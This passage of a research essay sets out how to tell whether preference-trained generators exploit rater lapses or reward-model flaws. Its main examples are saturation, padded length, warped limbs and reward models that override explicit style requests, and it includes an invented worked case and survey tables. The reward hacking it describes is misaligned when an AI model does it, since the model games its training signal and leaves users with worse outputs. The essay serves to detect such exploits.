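| It should not count | For F | Keep the standard and change votes, more often than a control group does | About the same as in the votes | Exploit of the raters' own lapses |
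| It may count, or they drop the standard on reflection | For F | Keep their votes | About the same as in the votes | Legitimate taste |
| They have no view, or they are divided | Any | Leave both alone, or change no more than the control group | Any | Undetermined |

The same feature can receive two verdicts. If F has more weight in the reward model than in the votes, the excess is an exploit of the reward model, even when the rest is a lapse or a legitimate taste. Researchers should decide in advance how close two weights must be to count as "about the same", because almost any two weights will look compatible in a small experiment.

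### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained an image generator on a reward model, and the requests are for documentary photographs. The raters are 100 people from the group whose votes trained the reward model.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Raters who say that extra saturation should not count | 78 of 100 |
| Choices of the more saturated picture in 2,000 matched judgements | 56% (0.24 logits) |
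| Share of those choices that raters reverse after seeing their pattern | 60% |
| Rise in the reward model's score from the same edit | 0.40 logits |
| Rise in the average reward during training | 1.0 logit |
| Rise in saturation during training | Same size as the edit |
| Trained generator's win rate over the original | 62% |
| The same win rate with saturation matched | 56% |

Raters disown the feature. The 95% confidence interval for the 78% figure is about 69% to 85%, so the true share is probably above the two-thirds minimum suggested earlier.

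The raters also reward saturation. They chose the saturated picture in 56% of 2,000 votes, and the interval, as before, runs from 53% to 59%, or from 0.12 to 0.36 logits. But that figure covers all 100 raters, including the 22 who didn't disown saturation. If the other 78 had split their votes evenly, those 22 could have produced the same total by choosing the saturated picture 77% of the time. The votes would then show a minority's taste and no lapse. Researchers therefore have to check the 78 separately. Suppose they also chose the saturated picture 56% of the time.

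The 60% reversal rate is hard to interpret because raters can also reverse their choices by chance. If every vote were an independent draw with a 56% chance of going to the saturated picture, raters who judged the same pairs again would reverse 44% of their choices of the saturated picture. Real raters are often inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that PRISM annotators gave to very similar exchanges, and the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in more than half of the cases. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

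The re-rating protocol therefore needs its control group. Suppose 50 raters see the summary of their votes and reverse 60% of their choices for the saturated picture, while the 50 controls reverse 35%. The summary accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. A rater who changes one vote will probably change several, so the safest approach is to count each rater as a single observation, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 44 points. The raters do seem to favor their standard over their original votes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

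Reversing only 11% of the choices would have brought the raters back to an even split, so the 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the choices were lapses. The reversals show whether raters side with their votes or their standard when the two conflict. The size of the lapse has to be measured from the matched pairs.

The next inference divides the reward model's weight between the two gaps. With a stated weight of zero,

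$$\underbrace{0.40 - 0}_{m-s} = \underbrace{0.24 - 0}_{\text{rater gap}} + \underbrace{0.40 - 0.24}_{\text{model gap}}.$$

Of the 0.40 logits, 0.24 matches what raters do, and the reward model adds the other 0.16. If the researchers estimated the 0.40 from 60 pictures, the interval for that 0.16 runs from about 0.03 to 0.29 logits, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human votes.

Training raised saturation by the same amount as the edit, so saturation contributed 0.40 of the 1.0-logit reward gain, or 40%. This assumes the edit changes the reward as much for the trained generator's pictures as for the test pictures.

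A 62% win rate in the votes corresponds to 0.49 logits, and a 56% win rate to 0.24. Matching saturation therefore removes 0.25 logits, about half of the gain in the votes. This agrees well with the 0.24 from the matched pairs. The fraction is imprecise because it is a ratio of two noisy numbers. With 1,000 independent votes on each comparison, its interval runs from roughly 20% to 80%.

Subtracting the gain in votes from the gain in reward shows what is left to explain:

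| Source of the gain | Reward (logits) | Votes (logits) | Reward without votes (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Saturation gained the generator 0.25 logits of votes by exploiting the raters' own lapses, and another 0.15 logits of reward, without votes to match, by exploiting the reward model. The generator also improved in ways unrelated to saturation, since it still wins 56% of comparisons without it. A further 0.36 logits of reward came from something that neither won votes nor appeared on the list. This may be a second exploit, or it may be an error of scale, if the reward model's scores overstate how often people agree with it.

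In another version of the example, only the raters' response to seeing the summary of their votes changes. They stand by their votes, reversing no more choices than the controls do, and most of the 78 drop their standard and say that they like documentary photographs to be vivid.

The raters' stated weight on saturation rises from zero to nearly the weight in their votes, so the rater gap disappears. The 0.25 logits now count as legitimate taste, and the developer can claim the full 62% win rate. The verdict on the other 0.15 does not change, because the reward model still gives saturation more weight than raters give it or think they should. If the raters had kept both their votes and their standard, the verdict on the 0.25 would be undetermined.

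### Length that brings information

Saturation is relatively easy to judge because an edit can add colour and change nothing else. Length is harder because longer responses usually contain more content, and people sometimes ask for them. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out.

Two kinds of matched pair help separate the cases. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was meant to add nothing. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and a version of it cut off partway. The judges could declare a tie. For the padded pairs, the table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

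| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

In the pairs where one answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Llama's preference for longer answers is therefore legitimate in these pairs but a fault in the padded ones, and a single coefficient for length would combine the two. The cut-off pairs were an easy test, though, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass. Only the padded pairs distinguish the judges.

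Adding information does not always improve an answer either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training run in which a checklist rewarded answers for including particular items. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items, but they also made more claims, each of which could be wrong. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests a third comparison, between an answer with true claims added and the same answer with false claims added. If raters reward both equally, they are rewarding the appearance of information.

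Expert readers may value length for reasons that no written standard captures. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work produced at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two documents, their choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% when they scored documents against a detailed list of criteria. The researchers created the levels by varying the prompts, so the intended order is open to dispute. Still, when experts' votes conflict with a list of criteria, a developer should look for something valuable that the list leaves out before overruling the votes.

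### Raters who disagree

In the invented case, 22 raters did not disown saturation. Some of them may want vivid photographs, and for them the 0.25 logits are an improvement, whatever the other 78 decide.

Professionals disagree about colour in this way. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 designers judge the same 600 pairs of app screens. On average, two designers picked the same winner only 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In written explanations of their choices on closely contested pairs, some praised darker or more saturated palettes as premium and expressive, while others preferred light, neutral ones as legible and trustworthy. A majority vote among these designers could put saturation on a list of disowned features, but it would not show that the minority was mistaken.

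Carelessness explains only part of such disagreement. In *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), 129 people rated artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos, including some items twice. Agreement between people was low, with an intraclass correlation of 0.19 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The same person's two ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. The measures are not strictly comparable, but people clearly agreed with themselves much more than with one another. They were still far from perfectly consistent, which is another reason to distrust a reversal rate without a control group.

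The standard early analysis of the problem in text is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two collections in which several annotators had judged each pair of chatbot answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. They then read a sample of the contested pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one for a pair:

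| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause in both. Raters may prefer long answers on average while differing sharply in how much detail they each want.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models from 2024, using the gap between two responses' scores to guess whether annotators had disagreed about the pair. With ordinary reward models, this worked slightly worse than chance (0.40 to 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance). An AI judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs, about as often as in the pairs on which annotators agreed (73%). A high score therefore doesn't show that raters agreed. Reward models that predict the spread of opinion as well as the average did better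 (0.58 to 0.65), but they are still too unreliable to replace asking several people.

Forced choices also don't show whether people would accept the option they rejected. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging every prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one answer that most judges found acceptable. The sample is small and the prompts were about contested local questions, but the format would suit disowned features. If most of the 78 raters find both the vivid and the muted photograph acceptable, the exploit does them little harm, but it matters much more if they find the vivid one unacceptable.

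When raters disagree, one option is to fit a separate model to each. In *DesignPref*, models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer better than a model trained on 20 times as much pooled data. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that individual models work better for people whose opinions are popular, and found no significant benefit from more annotations per person. So the people a majority's list misjudges are also the hardest to model individually.

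To reach a verdict, researchers should group raters by their stated standard and fill in the table separately for each group. In the invented case, the verdict might be an exploit for the 78 and legitimate taste for most of the 22. The developer still has to decide which raters a single generator should please, but won't do so unknowingly by averaging everyone's ratings.

### Requests for the disowned feature

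Some users want exactly what most raters reject. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to them. They started from the rating guidelines of VisionReward, an image reward model, which describe bad pictures in terms of lighting, colour, detail and other features. These descriptions are close to a majority's list of faults. Guo and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 300 plain captions to request two to four of these faults each, such as poor lighting or a noisy background.

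Image generators then made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten caption. Reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. A large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed well with people's, judged which picture fitted that caption better.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Chose the picture that fitted the request |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
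| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L only match pictures with text, and developers built several of the other scorers on similar models. The requests were therefore not too complicated to follow. Training on preferences seems to have made scorers favour a conventionally attractive picture over the one the user asked for. The percentages overstate how well some scorers did, because the rough picture appears to have been the right answer in nearly every pair, and a scorer that always chose it would do well. On a measure less affected by this imbalance, CLIP-L scored 0.81 and HPSv3 scored 0.39, with chance at 0.5.

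Generated pictures might be rough in ways that nobody would want, so Guo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,928 photographs from AVA, a large collection from a photography site. These photographs used blur, grain or extreme exposure in ways that looked deliberate. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the style. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale from about 0 to 15, even though the caption given to HPSv3 included the style. The difference was 13.2 points for pictures that imitated worn film and other analogue faults.

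Guo and colleagues trace this partly to how HPSv3's developers chose their data. The developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This removes noise, but also the votes of anyone with unusual taste. If the same annotators listed the features they disown, their list would support the reward model's scores, and both would be wrong for a photographer who wanted grain.

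The choice of raters can exclude whole traditions in the same way. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the LAION aesthetic predictor on 81,444 artworks from the WikiArt collection. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while 539 of the 4,602 cityscapes did. The scores that trained the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. In the same study, no item from the Metropolitan Museum's African, Egyptian or Islamic departments reached the threshold, but that result is harder to interpret because many of those items are objects, and the predictor favours paintings and photographs.

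One can reasonably argue that most people want attractive pictures and that a default should serve them. Guo and colleagues accept such a default when the user expresses no other wish. They object to applying it to explicit requests, where there is no obvious reason for the majority's taste to override the user's. They also note that Google's generator Nano Banana handled both kinds of request well, so a generator can serve one group without failing the other.

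When a prompt explicitly asks for grain, grain comes off the list of disowned features for that prompt, but removing grain may still be an exploit. If training makes pictures cleaner when users ask for rough ones, the reward has risen while the pictures serve those users worse. Checking against the majority's list will not catch this, because hardly anyone disowns a clean picture.

Sorting the requests also introduces errors. Ban and colleagues used a language model to label how strictly each prompt limited what the generator could add. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels, and they agreed with it on whether the limits were strict for 89.5% of them. If about a tenth of prompts are similarly mislabelled as to whether they ask for saturation, those errors alone could hide a small exploit or make one appear where none exists. Researchers can exclude the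 ambiguous prompts and check whether the verdict still holds.

### Exploits that nobody thought to disown

Raters can disown only the features they think of or that a researcher shows them. Few would have named photorealism, because it is often a virtue. Ban and colleagues identified it by examining failures. Triple spaces between words, which raised one text reward model's scores, are even less likely to come up in a questionnaire.

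Other exploits are faults so obvious that nobody thinks to list them. With every reward they tried, Hong and colleagues found that the trained generators produced warped objects, duplicated limbs and merged figures. They then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one with such faults. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. If asked, raters would certainly say that a third arm should count against a portrait, but nobody working from a list of superficial features such as gloss and contrast would ask them.

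An exploit can also be an omission. When Ban and colleagues applied their method to a second generator, Ideogram 4, they found that training could badly damage its ability to draw legible text, and they added a separate reward to protect that ability. Raters comparing two pictures without text have no reason to mention this loss.

The accounting in the invented case gives some warning of such problems. With the listed features subtracted, the reward had still risen by 0.36 logits more than the votes, which would justify a search for further exploits. But this check, like an audit of the comparisons that a trained generator lost, detects only exploits that fail to win votes. An unlisted feature that also sways raters will be in the comparisons the generator won, so researchers should examine a sample of those as well, describe what the winning outputs have in common, and ask raters about anything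 new.
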